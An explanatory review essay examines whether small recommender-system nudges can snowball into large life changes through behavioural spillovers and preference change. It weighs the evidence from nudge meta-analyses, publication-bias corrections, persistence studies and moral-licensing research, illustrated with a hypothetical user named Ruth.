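# How small algorithmic nudges might lead to large life changes: behavioural spillovers and preference change

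## What is the claim that small algorithmic nudges can lead to large life changes?

Recommender systems are programs that select and rank items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. They suggest songs on Spotify, products in online shops and posts in social media feeds, and most of the choices they influence are small. In 2022 and 2023, Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong argued that these influences can spread through a person's behaviour and preferences until their life has changed a good deal. They state the argument most plainly in *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a March 2023 article on the OECD's AI policy website, which uses terms from behavioural science and economics.

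Suppose Ruth goes to Portuguese classes on Tuesday and Thursday evenings and watches videos on her phone before bed. In October she watches two long films about restoring old motorbikes, and the app begins to put similar films at the top of her feed at around eleven. She now falls asleep at one instead of half past eleven. She is tired on Tuesdays, skips a class, falls behind, skips more, and in January does not enrol again. Nobody has forbidden her anything and no single evening mattered much, but by the summer she reads about motorbikes, has friends who ride them, and finds it odd that she ever wanted to learn Portuguese.

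The order of the videos is part of Ruth's choice architecture, the environment in which she chooses. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, called such architecture "pervasive and inevitable" and listed websites, cafeterias and hospitals among the places that have one. A feed must have some order, so the only alternative to one order is another. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "nudge", which they defined as any aspect of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (reprinted in the Cato Institute's *Some Noodging About Nudging*). Moving the motorbike films to the top of the feed fits that definition, but paying Ruth to watch them would not.

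Recommenders routinely nudge people in this sense. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) classes showing only a small part of what is available as a hiding nudge, and ranking that part as a positioning nudge. It also notes that Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to benefit the person who receives them, so on a strict reading an airline website that steers customers towards extras they do not need is not nudging them. Franklin and his co-authors call such self-serving nudges "sludge". Their argument needs only the looser sense of "nudge", which applies whoever benefits.

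The app records what Ruth opens and how long she stays, but it cannot observe what she wants. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference, and one that a person reports when asked a stated preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that platforms have largely given up on stated preferences, such as ratings, because these predict behaviour less well. But choices are ambiguous evidence. When Ruth watches until one in the morning, she may prefer films to sleep, or she may prefer sleep but fail to put the phone down, and the record looks the same either way. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in 2018. Without some assumption about what is good or reasonable for a person, no amount of observation reveals both the person's preferences and how rationally the person pursues them.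 The OECD article gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who does not want anyone to offer him drinks, whatever his past purchases suggest.

The missed classes are, loosely speaking, a behavioural spillover, which is the effect that changing one behaviour has on another that nobody was targeting. Krpan, Galizzi and Dolan (2019), in *Looking at spillovers in the mirror*, give the example of a nudge to exercise more, after which people might eat more, eat less, or even give a different amount to charity. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Dolan and Galizzi (2015), in *Like ripples on a pond*, require two different behaviours in sequence, an intervention aimed at the first, and an underlying motive, conscious or not, that links the two. A person who recycles and then feels entitled to drive more would qualify. They exclude responses to prices and financial incentives, as well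 as priming, where mere exposure to a word or picture takes the place of the first behaviour. Ruth's missed classes may not count under their definition, because fatigue, rather than a motive, links them to the late films. The OECD article defines spillovers more widely, as any influence of behaviour in one context on behaviour in another. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* reports that the field still has no agreed definition, and that studies have measured spillovers inconsistently as a result.

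### The claim as its authors made it

The idea began with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that an algorithm that maximises a reward will learn to alter its environment, and that a recommender's environment is the user's mind. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) name this remark as the origin of their work. They thought that engineers and behavioural scientists had accepted that algorithms change users' behaviour but had left preference change "unacknowledged", the word used on one of their slides.

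Franklin and colleagues then argued that people's preferences guide what they do, but what they do also forms new preferences, so anyone who changes behaviour on a large scale is probably changing preferences as well. They called for a new field, "preference science", to study how this happens. In a second paper that year, *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, the four applied the idea to European law. The OECD article added spillovers to this argument. It concluded that, because of spillovers and preference change, changes in people's behaviour over time can produce "more profound changes to their life, which can be perceived as manipulation". People will want some of these changes, but the article predicts that many will be unwelcome and describes those as negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that a transaction imposes on someone outside it.

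The wording is more cautious than the section heading above it, which describes large-scale manipulation emerging from small-scale influence. "Can" means only that this is possible, and there is no estimate of how often it happens or to how many people. "Perceived as manipulation" is weaker than "is manipulation". Ruth might feel manipulated by an app whose designers never thought about her classes. She might equally not feel manipulated, since by the summer she likes motorbikes. The label "externality" fits awkwardly because Ruth is the app's customer and hardly a bystander.

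Others have since made related claims about populations. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by the Swedish government agency Kommerskollegium, describes the effects of lawful recommendation, ranking and nudging on markets and societies as gradual, cumulative and diffuse, and therefore hard to trace to any one company or breach of law. The claim made by Franklin and his co-authors is in principle easier to check because it concerns what happens to one person.

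### The causal diagram

Franklin and colleagues summarise their view in a diagram with four elements: behaviour, preference, capability and choice architecture. Capability means a person's physical and psychological skills, including knowledge, attention and willpower. Choice architecture includes the layout of a screen, but also time, location, language and what other people do and approve of. They adapted the scheme from COM-B, a standard model in behavioural science that explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. Arrows join every pair of elements, and half of the pairs influence each other in both directions.

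| Connection | Grounds that Franklin and colleagues give | What it might mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Choice architecture and behaviour, both ways | Surroundings influence what people do, and people's actions alter their surroundings | Films at the top of the feed lead her to watch, and her watching brings more of them to the top |
| Capability and behaviour, both ways | Practice builds skill, and people avoid what they find difficult | Missed classes weaken her Portuguese, so she misses more |
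| Behaviour and preference, both ways | People do what they like, and their past actions create new likes | She watches because she enjoys the films, and enjoys them more for having watched |
| Choice architecture to capability | Some environments teach more than others | The feed teaches her about carburettors |
| Choice architecture to preference | Likes and dislikes respond to what is present | A picture of an engine makes her want to see the film |
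| Capability to preference | People on average prefer activities that come easily to them | She begins to dislike grammar exercises that she can no longer do |

In this scheme, preference directly affects only behaviour, and it affects capability and choice architecture through behaviour. This suits a recommender system, whose only input is also behaviour. The paper gives the least attention to the arrow from behaviour back to choice architecture, covering it in a single clause without a citation, yet personalised software alters this arrow most. Ruth's feed can rearrange itself while she is watching, whereas what pupils eat in a school cafeteria does little to rearrange the counter by the next day.

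The framework is presented as preliminary and contains no numbers. Each arrow represents an influence without specifying how strong it is, how long it takes, or whether it would persist through two or three further arrows.

Even so, the diagram raises a problem for practitioners' common defence that they merely influence behaviour and leave people free to choose otherwise. Sunstein (2017) gives the fullest version of this defence in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, where he describes nudging as a paternalism of means that respects people's ends. He compares it to a GPS device, which knows the roads better than the driver does but lets the driver pick the destination. If behaviour shapes preference, however, influencing the means can also change the ends. A driver whose GPS went past the sea every morning might, after a year, want to live there. Franklin and colleagues conclude that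 practices in AI and behavioural science can be much more manipulative than this defence suggests.

Their objection works against the short form of the defence, but less well against Sunstein, who concedes that nudges sometimes alter or even construct preferences. He quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. He also imagines a woman called Mary whose employer or insurer enrols her in a cheap health plan, which she then prefers. Had she started with an expensive plan, she would have preferred that one. Since Mary will approve of either result, her approval cannot settle which default to choose, and Sunstein thinks someone has to ask directly which plan is better for her welfare. But his answer assumes a choice architect who is trying to find out what is good for Mary. Franklin and his co-authors worry about recommenders that aim at clicks, purchases and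 time on the platform, and pursuing those targets doesn't require anyone to ask about welfare.

### Four changes that share one name

Much depends on what counts as a preference. Franklin and colleagues define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. This deliberately broad definition includes attitudes, habits, emotional reactions and some beliefs. Ashton and Franklin (2022) later call the term "unconscionably vague" in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, since writers also use it for moods and for beliefs about the world, but they accept the vagueness for now. (Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences.) The vagueness may be tolerable in a call for research, but it is a problem for a test, because at least four different things could have happened to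 Ruth.

Her tastes may have changed, so that she now enjoys motorbikes more than Portuguese and would still do so even if she were well rested, knew everything she knew in October, and had kept her place in the class.

Her beliefs may have changed instead. She wanted to learn Portuguese to talk to her sister's in-laws. She still wants to talk to them, but a video has persuaded her that a translation app will be enough. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) distinguishes fundamental changes in what we want from changes that follow from new information about something we already wanted. It adds that some philosophers doubt whether fundamental changes ever occur. If she lost interest in Portuguese because of a mistaken belief, better information might revive her interest, but not if her tastes had changed.

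A third possibility is habit. Ruth picks up the phone at eleven because that is when she usually does, though she doesn't much want to. A week in a house with no signal might break the habit.

Finally, her circumstances may have changed while her preferences stayed the same, and that alone can change a life a great deal. The class is full, her friends from it have moved on, and she is too tired to catch up, but she would go back tomorrow if she could.

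It is sometimes disputed whether a nudge has changed a preference. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden's reply to Sunstein about a patient whose doctor steers him towards an operation by stressing its benefits. Sunstein treats the patient's new view as a preference that the nudge constructed. Sugden thinks it is a mistake to describe nudges as causing changes in preference, and says instead that the doctor directs the patient's attention. If Sugden is right, many apparent changes of taste on a screen may last only as long as whatever drew the user's attention is there.

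The definition of a preference can also decide in advance whether Ruth's preferences changed. If preferences merely describe behaviour, as some economists hold, then hers changed by definition on the first night she stayed up, and there is nothing left to discover. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view and treat preferences as mental states. The claim is interesting only if a preference is something in Ruth's mind that could have stayed the same while her behaviour changed. In that case, a log of her viewing cannot by itself show that her preference changed.

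### The links in the argument

The argument joins several empirical claims, and each could be true or false whatever the fate of the others.

1. A first push: the new order of the feed makes Ruth watch more than she would have watched under the old one.
2. Persistence: she goes on watching late after the app has stopped promoting the films.
3. Spread: late viewing alters behaviour that nobody was steering, such as her sleep or her attendance.
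4. Preference change: she comes to want different things, in the narrow sense of a new taste.
5. Reinforcement: the system learns from her new behaviour and pushes further in the same direction.

Writers on the subject sometimes move through these links quickly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), for instance, starts from the premise that a system adjusts its interaction to what it has learned about someone's preferences, and concludes that the system changes those preferences by learning them. For that to happen, the person's behaviour must change and then what they want must change, and either step might fail to occur. Reinforcement also makes the other links harder to observe. Ashton and Franklin point out that once a system has been adapting to its users for a while, it may predict them well because it has learned what they like, or because it has altered them until they became easy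 to predict.

A life can change even if not all the links hold. Ruth could lose her Portuguese class through the first and third links alone. Reinforcement can also substitute for persistence, because an effect that would otherwise fade within days will last as long as the push continues.

A feedback loop can turn a small nudge into a large change, but a weak loop adds little. Suppose the reordered feed adds ten minutes to Ruth's nightly viewing, and each extra minute leads the system to make changes that add a further fraction *g* of a minute, which has the same effect in turn. The total increase is then 10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …), or 10/(1 − *g*) minutes. The ten minutes become 12.5 if *g* is 0.2 and 100 if *g* is 0.9.

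A small change can also have a large effect when it falls close to a threshold, such as a course's enrolment date or the limit on a person's free evenings. If Ruth had missed two fewer classes, she might have signed up again in January, and she would have lost only some sleep to the motorbike films.

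## How large is one nudge, and do repeated nudges add up?

Researchers have tested the first step, the initial nudge, in hundreds of experiments. To compare results measured in different units, such as minutes, dollars and vegetarian meals, they convert them to a standardised effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between the averages of the nudged and control groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. If nightly viewing has a standard deviation of 40 minutes across users, a nudge that adds an average of eight minutes has a *d* of 0.2.

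*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect size of *d* = 0.43. At that size, about two thirds of nudged people end up above the control group's average, compared with half if the nudge did nothing. The paper reported a "moderate publication bias", and within months two other teams argued that the bias was large enough to account for nearly the whole effect.

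### Publication bias

Studies with striking results are more likely to be published. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 and many teams test it honestly, each with 50 people per group. Most of their estimates will fall between about −0.3 and 0.5 by chance, and only those above about 0.39 will count as statistically significant successes by the usual standard. If journals publish only those, every published estimate will be at least about four times the true effect.

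Statisticians have two main ways of correcting for publication bias. Selection models estimate how much more likely some results were to be published than others, and adjust for the missing ones. Small-study models test whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and extrapolate to the effect expected in a perfectly precise study. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, applied both to the Mertens data, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

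Their title is easy to misread, because on that estimate the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When the team kept only the most precise result from each study, the average effect rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as likely if nudges had some average effect as if they had none. There was strong evidence that giving people information had no effect on average. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, had an average effect of 0.12 or 0.23 depending on the method, but the evidence was still weak. Reordering a feed is probably a change of this kind.

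The other team, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used only a selection model and got −0.01. An average near zero could mean that nudges help and backfire about equally often, with the failures unpublished, or that most do next to nothing while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the published effects, 91% of them positive, are consistent with both explanations, and that both critical teams got an average near zero partly because they assumed that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A method without that assumption, applied only to the positive results, estimates their mean at 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

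Leaving out the negative results almost guarantees a positive answer, so 0.37 is a poor forecast for a new nudge. The point about variation still holds, though. Maier and colleagues also found evidence in every domain except finance that true effects vary.

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, doubt that the average effect means anything. They found that the largest food effect in the collection, a *d* of 3.08, came from a university cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when portions were 50% larger. The smallest came from an online survey in which people chose dinner from an imaginary menu that had been rearranged. Someone planning a nudge would learn little from the average of such different interventions. The 3.08 is also partly an artefact, because *d* divides the difference in consumption by its variation, and there was little variation when many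 customers cleared their plates. Replication Index puts the effect on calories over the whole meal at about 0.8.

Government nudge units keep records of trials that failed, so their data can help correct for studies missing from journals. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every eligible trial run by two of the largest American units. On average, the units' nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. The academic figure also depends partly on a single paper about banana prices. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), Simonsohn,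 Nelson and Simmons report that dropping that paper lowers the figure to 6.4 points.

The units' starting level was about 17.5%, so 1.4 points is roughly 0.04 standard deviations. That figure comes mostly from letters, reminders and simplified forms. According to the 2020 working paper, the comparison left out default changes, which are among the strongest nudges known.

Newer syntheses have not settled the dispute. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and "boosts", which teach people to decide better. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Hu and colleagues (2025) combined fourteen meta-analyses of nudges alone. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, their average of 0.27 held up when they averaged across models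 of publication bias but vanished when they corrected for small-study effects. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found the same split in 144 estimates of how well interventions encourage climate-friendly behaviour without paying people. Their full analysis reduced the average benefit from 0.093 to zero, with strong evidence for no effect. When they left out the models that correct for small-study effects, the average was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive.

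The correction for publication bias is right if small studies report larger effects because those that find no effect go unpublished. But if small teams get larger effects by doing more for each participant, the correction removes real effects. For an ordinary nudge aimed at a large population, an effect between zero and 0.1 is a fair guess. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 40,000 observations to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably, which few university teams can manage but a large platform easily could.

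### What is left when the nudging stops

A city might send someone one letter about a late tax bill, but Ruth sees her feed every night. How much repeated nudges add up depends on how much of each nudge's effect remains when the next one arrives.

Some of the best evidence comes from household electricity use. Opower, a company that works for utilities, mails households reports that compare their energy use with that of 100 similar neighbours and suggest ways to save. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. A control group received no reports. After about two years, Opower stopped sending reports to a randomly chosen subset of the households that had been receiving them.

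At first, consumption dropped within days of each report and then gradually rose again, fast enough that the savings might have disappeared within a few months without another report. After the first four reports, these swings flattened, and the immediate drop was about a fifth as large. When the reports eventually stopped, the savings shrank by only 10 to 20% a year. Regulators had typically assumed that the savings would end as soon as the reports did, and so underestimated them by more than half.

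Allcott and Rogers think that repeated reports left households with a "capital stock" of habits, efficient light bulbs and appliances, but they could not separate their effects. Joining the utilities' own schemes for things like insulation and new refrigerators explained only a small share of the saving. The difference between habits and equipment matters a good deal for preference change, because a household with a better refrigerator saves electricity whether or not anyone in it has changed. The reports also kept working, since households that still received them in years three to five saved 50 to 60% more than households that no longer did.

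Automatic pension saving, long the best-known example of a successful nudge, seems to have a smaller effect than early research suggested. Under automatic enrolment, a new employee pays into a company retirement plan unless she opts out. Under automatic escalation, her contribution rises each year unless she objects. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced one or both, comparing 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. A projection from the first year of employment, using assumptions based on early research, put the extra saving at 2.6% of income. When Choi and colleagues tracked what employees actually did, they found an increase of 0.6% of income. On a salary of $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

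Part of the gain disappeared because employees whom nobody had enrolled raised their own contributions over time. The nudge had partly brought forward saving that would have happened anyway. Similarly, if Ruth would have tired of Portuguese by Easter anyway, the feed only made that happen sooner.

Many employees also refused the escalator. Across 21 plans, 43% accepted the first scheduled rise and 29% the third, whereas earlier work had suggested that about 85% would accept. Others left their jobs, often before they were entitled to keep their employer's matching contributions, and leavers withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. Nine firms is a small sample, and acceptance of the escalator was higher among clients of Vanguard, a large plan administrator. But when Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's acceptance rates instead, the extra saving was still only about 1% of income at firms with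 escalation.

### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose a feed pushes someone by *n* standard deviations each week, and a share *r* of whatever effect has built up survives from one week to the next. If *x*(*t*) is the total effect after *t* weeks, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *r* · *x*(*t*) + *n*

Starting from zero, the total after *t* weeks is *n*(1 − *r*ᵗ)/(1 − *r*). If *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *n*/(1 − *r*), where the amount that fades each week equals the amount the nudge adds. Suppose *n* is 0.02 standard deviations, about half the average effect in the nudge units. If nightly viewing has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, one week's nudge adds 48 seconds a night to Ruth's viewing, too little for her to notice.

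| Share surviving each week (*r*) | Level at which the total settles | Total after 52 weeks | Ruth's extra viewing per night after 52 weeks | Time for half to fade once the pushes stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Under 2 minutes | 1 week |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.37 | About 15 minutes | 13 to 14 weeks |
| 1 | Never settles | 1.04 | About 42 minutes | Never |

Doubling the push doubles every total in the table, but raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the final level by ten. Persistence therefore matters more than the size of one push, at least over realistic ranges, because a nudge of 0.2 would be remarkable in a trial of a million people, while an effect that lasts months instead of days is ordinary.

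The model breaks down if taken too literally. If the effect fades by 10 to 20% a year, as it did with the energy reports, the weekly *r* is between 0.996 and 0.998. With *n* at 0.02, the total would then settle between five and ten standard deviations, and Ruth would watch three to seven extra hours every night. But neither *n* nor *r* stays fixed. Households responded less to each new report, while the saving they had already made became harder to undo. Ruth also has limited time to watch each night. None of these trials measured *r* for a recommender. It could change with use, since a habit would raise it and a system that learns from its users can keep renewing the nudge.

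### Small averages and single steps

An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in fifty moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest did not move. Comparing group averages cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the nudge. The nudge units' effect of 1.4 percentage points must have varied between people, since each person either did the thing or did not. If the nudge put nobody off, it changed what 14 people in every thousand did. But it could also have persuaded 50 and put off 36.

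The total effect of repeated nudges depends heavily on whether the same people respond every time. If each weekly nudge permanently converts a random 2% of the users who have not yet changed, about 65% of all users will have changed after a year, compared with 2% if the same people respond every week.

When an intervention's average effect is disappointing, researchers can easily find a subgroup that seems strongly affected, even if no such group exists. Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment that sent high-school students text messages telling them to dim the lights and get into bed. The messages had no detectable effect on sleep among all 46 participants. Among the 20 who were white and not Hispanic, the estimated effect was 1.18, which is enormous, and for the others the estimate pointed the opposite way. Of these results, the Mertens data include only the 1.18. With so few people,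 splitting the sample will often produce one group in which the treatment seems to have worked.

A single nudge can be enough to cause a large change if the step it prompts is hard to reverse. *Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes behaviour that lasts once chosen, such as joining a pension plan, from behaviour that a person must repeat, such as exercise, and predicts that nudges work better for the first kind. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the pension evidence shows that changing jobs can undo even a choice that lasts without further effort. But an employee who leaves before she is entitled to keep her employer's contributions loses them permanently, even if she later becomes a keen saver.

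Ruth's enrolment date in January works in a similar way. Suppose her classmates' inclination to continue follows a bell curve, and those above the average sign up again. A feed that lowers everyone's inclination by 0.04 standard deviations on that day, the most that the feed with *r* = 0.5 ever achieves, changes the decision of about 16 students in a thousand. If only those more than two standard deviations above the average would have signed up, it changes about two in a thousand. By February the effect may have worn off completely, but the students it kept from signing up will still have to wait for the next course.

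## Does changing one behaviour change others?

The order of Ruth's feed directly affected only what she watched. She lost the Portuguese class only because the effect spread to her sleep and her attendance. Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on whether changing one behaviour changes another, but mostly with good deeds, recycling and diets, and hardly ever with feeds.

Dolan and Galizzi sort spillovers by direction. Suppose a campaign persuades someone to go running after work. If she then eats a healthier dinner to build on the run, they call the spillover promoting. If she decides she has earned a large slice of cake, it is permitting. A purging spillover begins with a lapse, as when she spends the evening on the sofa and eats less to make up for it. One lapse can also promote another, as when she writes the day off and has the cake as well. Dieting researchers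 call this the "what-the-hell" effect.

People like to be consistent with what they have already done, which would explain promoting spillovers. They also judge what they are like partly from their own actions, so a few runs may convince someone that she is a healthy person (and perhaps give her new tastes). But a flattering self-image can also lead to moral licensing, in which a person who has just done something good feels entitled to do something less good.

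Dolan and Galizzi express these ideas in a model adapted from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. A person draws satisfaction from several "accounts", such as health, career, family and friendship. An action adds to an account directly, through its results, and indirectly, through what she learns about herself by taking it. It can also change how much weight she gives that account the next day. Wearing a charity's pin might remind someone that she cares about other people and lead her to give more the next day. If she already thought of herself as generous, wearing the pin may satisfy her wish to be generous, and she gives less. Because the model allows either result, a researcher can use it to predict someone's behaviour only if they already know her self-image.

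Limited time, money and attention can link two behaviours even when self-image plays no part. If Ruth's viewing grows by 15 minutes a night, she has to spend about 90 fewer hours a year on something else. That time could come from sleep, Portuguese or other videos, and if it comes from other videos, nothing outside the phone has changed. Such links probably count as spillovers only in the OECD article's wider sense.

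### Small requests and large ones

The classic promoting spillover is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser demonstrated it in 1966 with two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In one, a caller asked some women a few questions about the soaps they used at home. Three days later he rang again and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the large request. Of those who had agreed to answer questions but were never asked them, 33% agreed.

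In the other experiment, the large request was to put a big "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Among households that nobody had visited before, 17% agreed. Among those that an earlier visitor had asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Among those first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving or signs, 47% agreed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes to a request begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

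Both experiments were small, with 36 women per condition in the soap experiment and about 20 to 25 households per condition in the other. The gap of 31 percentage points in the soap experiment has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 52 points. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of such studies and found a small average effect, with nearly half the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. More recently, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 37 results from studies that asked for help, donations or similar good deeds, and found a fairly large average effect of 0.44. Selective publication of striking results may partly explain that figure, since the average sample was only about 90 people.

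Even if the effect is real, it may have little relevance to feeds. Ruth didn't agree to anything when the next film began to play, whereas people in these studies had to answer another person's request, so those who agreed made a small public commitment.

### Moral licensing

Research on licensing grew after three studies by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001. Participants who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were afterwards more likely to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. Ferguson and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.87 for the original work and 0.15 for a later replication across many laboratories. Attempts to repeat other well-known licensing experiments found no licensing effect, and in one case people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity rather than less.

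Two early meta-analyses had put the average effect of moral licensing just above 0.3. Both left out experiments whose authors had not predicted licensing, which, as Ferguson and colleagues point out, made them more likely to find it. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed the larger dataset. One correction for publication bias reduced the average to −0.05 and another to 0.18. They thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

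Moral licensing may depend on whether other people are watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. They reasoned that a good deed earns a person a good reputation, which makes a later lapse less damaging in front of people who know of that reputation. After they corrected for publication bias, the average licensing effect was 0.51 in experiments where others could observe the participants and −0.01 where nobody could. The data favoured the presence of licensing under observation by about nine to one, and its absence in private by about the same ratio.

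Ferguson and colleagues divided the experiments differently. They pooled 217 results from 31,242 people who had done, recalled or imagined something good, and compared them with control groups. In the table, positive numbers mean licensing and negative numbers mean consistency.

| Experiments in which | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| the later behaviour was bad, such as cheating | 0.25 |
| the later behaviour was good, such as donating | −0.07 |
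| participants imagined or promised a good deed, or described their own virtues | 0.17 |
| participants actually did a good deed | −0.16 |
| the two behaviours belonged to different domains | 0.17 |
| the two behaviours belonged to the same domain | −0.06 |
| researchers used a foot-in-the-door request for a good deed | −0.44 |
| researchers used any other method | 0.11 |

The rows overlap a good deal. Foot-in-the-door studies usually involve an actual good deed followed by a request for another, so they count towards several of the negative numbers. In a separate analysis of 132 results, people who had begun with something bad tended to make up for it with something good (average effect 0.27). Ferguson and colleagues found no condition in which one bad act reliably led to another, which counts against the "what-the-hell" effect, at least for moral behaviour within a single session.

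The two meta-analyses could both be right, because whether a lapse had an audience and whether it involved cheating are different features of an experiment, and either might matter. But neither team could assign these features at random, so the experiments with an audience may have differed from the others in ways that nobody coded. Ferguson and colleagues also concede that existing theories do not readily explain the pattern they found.

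Licensing is unlikely to explain what happened to Ruth. She was alone, and watching a film about carburettors is not a good deed. Licensing is a more plausible worry for an app that shows a user's runs to her friends.

### Recycling, energy and food

Most research on spillovers between everyday habits concerns the environment. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 effects from 22 studies in which an intervention had changed one green behaviour and researchers had measured another. On average, people became somewhat more likely to say they would do the second behaviour (an effect of 0.17), but they actually did it very slightly less (−0.03).

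Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated this work with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. They included a study only if its intervention had clearly increased the first behaviour or had reminded people of something green they had done before, since otherwise there would be nothing to spill over. The average effect was 0.15 on intentions and 0.01 on behaviour, and they report strong evidence that behaviour did not change on average. The interval for behaviour, from −0.13 to 0.16, rules out a large average spillover but not one as big as the direct effect of an ordinary nudge.

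Someone who has just received a leaflet on saving energy can guess what the researchers hope to hear about water, and can say it without changing what they do. This may partly explain why intentions changed when behaviour did not. As with nudges themselves, an average effect of zero may also hide opposite changes, if some participants go on to do more and others do less because they feel they have done enough.

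### The credit-card reminders

Spillovers are easier to see where both behaviours use the same limited resource. *Side Effects of Nudging* (Medina, 2021) reports a trial with users of a Brazilian app that helps people manage their money. The trial's registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), describes 26,069 users who had all recently paid a late fee on a credit-card bill. Over two billing cycles in late 2015, about 10,000 of them received alerts near the due date, and some of these users also received earlier messages encouraging them to set money aside. A control group of 10,090 received neither.

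Credit card payment reminders reduced late-payment fees by 14%, but overdraft fees on current accounts rose by 9%. Suppose a user has 800 reais in her account, owes 900 on her card, and gets paid in four days. Without a reminder, she forgets the bill and pays a late fee. With one, she pays the full 900, overdraws her account by 100 reais, and incurs an overdraft fee instead. In an earlier analysis, Medina found that 31% of the users who avoided a late payment incurred overdraft fees instead.

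Total fees rose by 5% for people who had used overdrafts before and fell by 15% for everyone else. A study that measured only late fees would have found a benefit for both groups.

Medina's explanation is that a reminder draws attention to one bill and makes it seem more important than it is. A simpler explanation is that when people with little money put more of it in one place, they have less in another. Both probably contributed to the harm, since the user in the example could have waited until payday and compared the two charges, but the notification was about only one.

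Encouraging people to save does not always lead them to borrow more. In *Does Saving Cause Borrowing?*, Medina and Pagel (2023) studied 3.1 million bank customers who received text messages encouraging them to save. The most responsive customers increased their savings by 5.1%, roughly $225 a month after adjusting for local prices. They did this by spending less, and their credit-card debt did not change.

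A spillover can also be welcome. *When Nudges Spill Over* (Brown, Grodzicki and Medina, 2023) reports that when an American law restricted the marketing of credit cards to students, they used cards less and their student loan balances rose by 8.4%. In the paper's survey, poor financial decisions were common among students and were associated with higher card debt. Its model implies that the law left students better off overall.

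People can run short of attention, just as they can run short of money. In *Does Promoting One Healthy Behavior Detract from Others?*, Trachtman (2024) used messages and payments to encourage American adults, recruited through a Facebook advertisement in early 2019, to meditate and to log their meals using their phones. Encouraging either activity reduced completion of the other by 19 to 29%. This experiment is much closer to Ruth's situation than recycling is, but nobody paid her to watch films, and payments may have spillovers that a change in presentation does not.

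### The act or the message

Interventions that increased meditation or meal logging more did not necessarily reduce the other activity more. If meditating had simply left less time for logging meals, we would expect larger increases in one to come with larger decreases in the other. So perhaps the messages themselves caused some of the decrease by directing people's attention to one task.

Picard and Banerjee (2026), in *Unpacking the side effects of social norm nudges*, designed an experiment to distinguish side effects caused by the change in behaviour from those caused by the nudge itself. Suppose a letter persuades households to use less water, and they then recycle less. They may feel that saving water was enough, in which case the campaign might do better to target another behaviour. Or the letter may have annoyed them, in which case the campaign should rewrite it.

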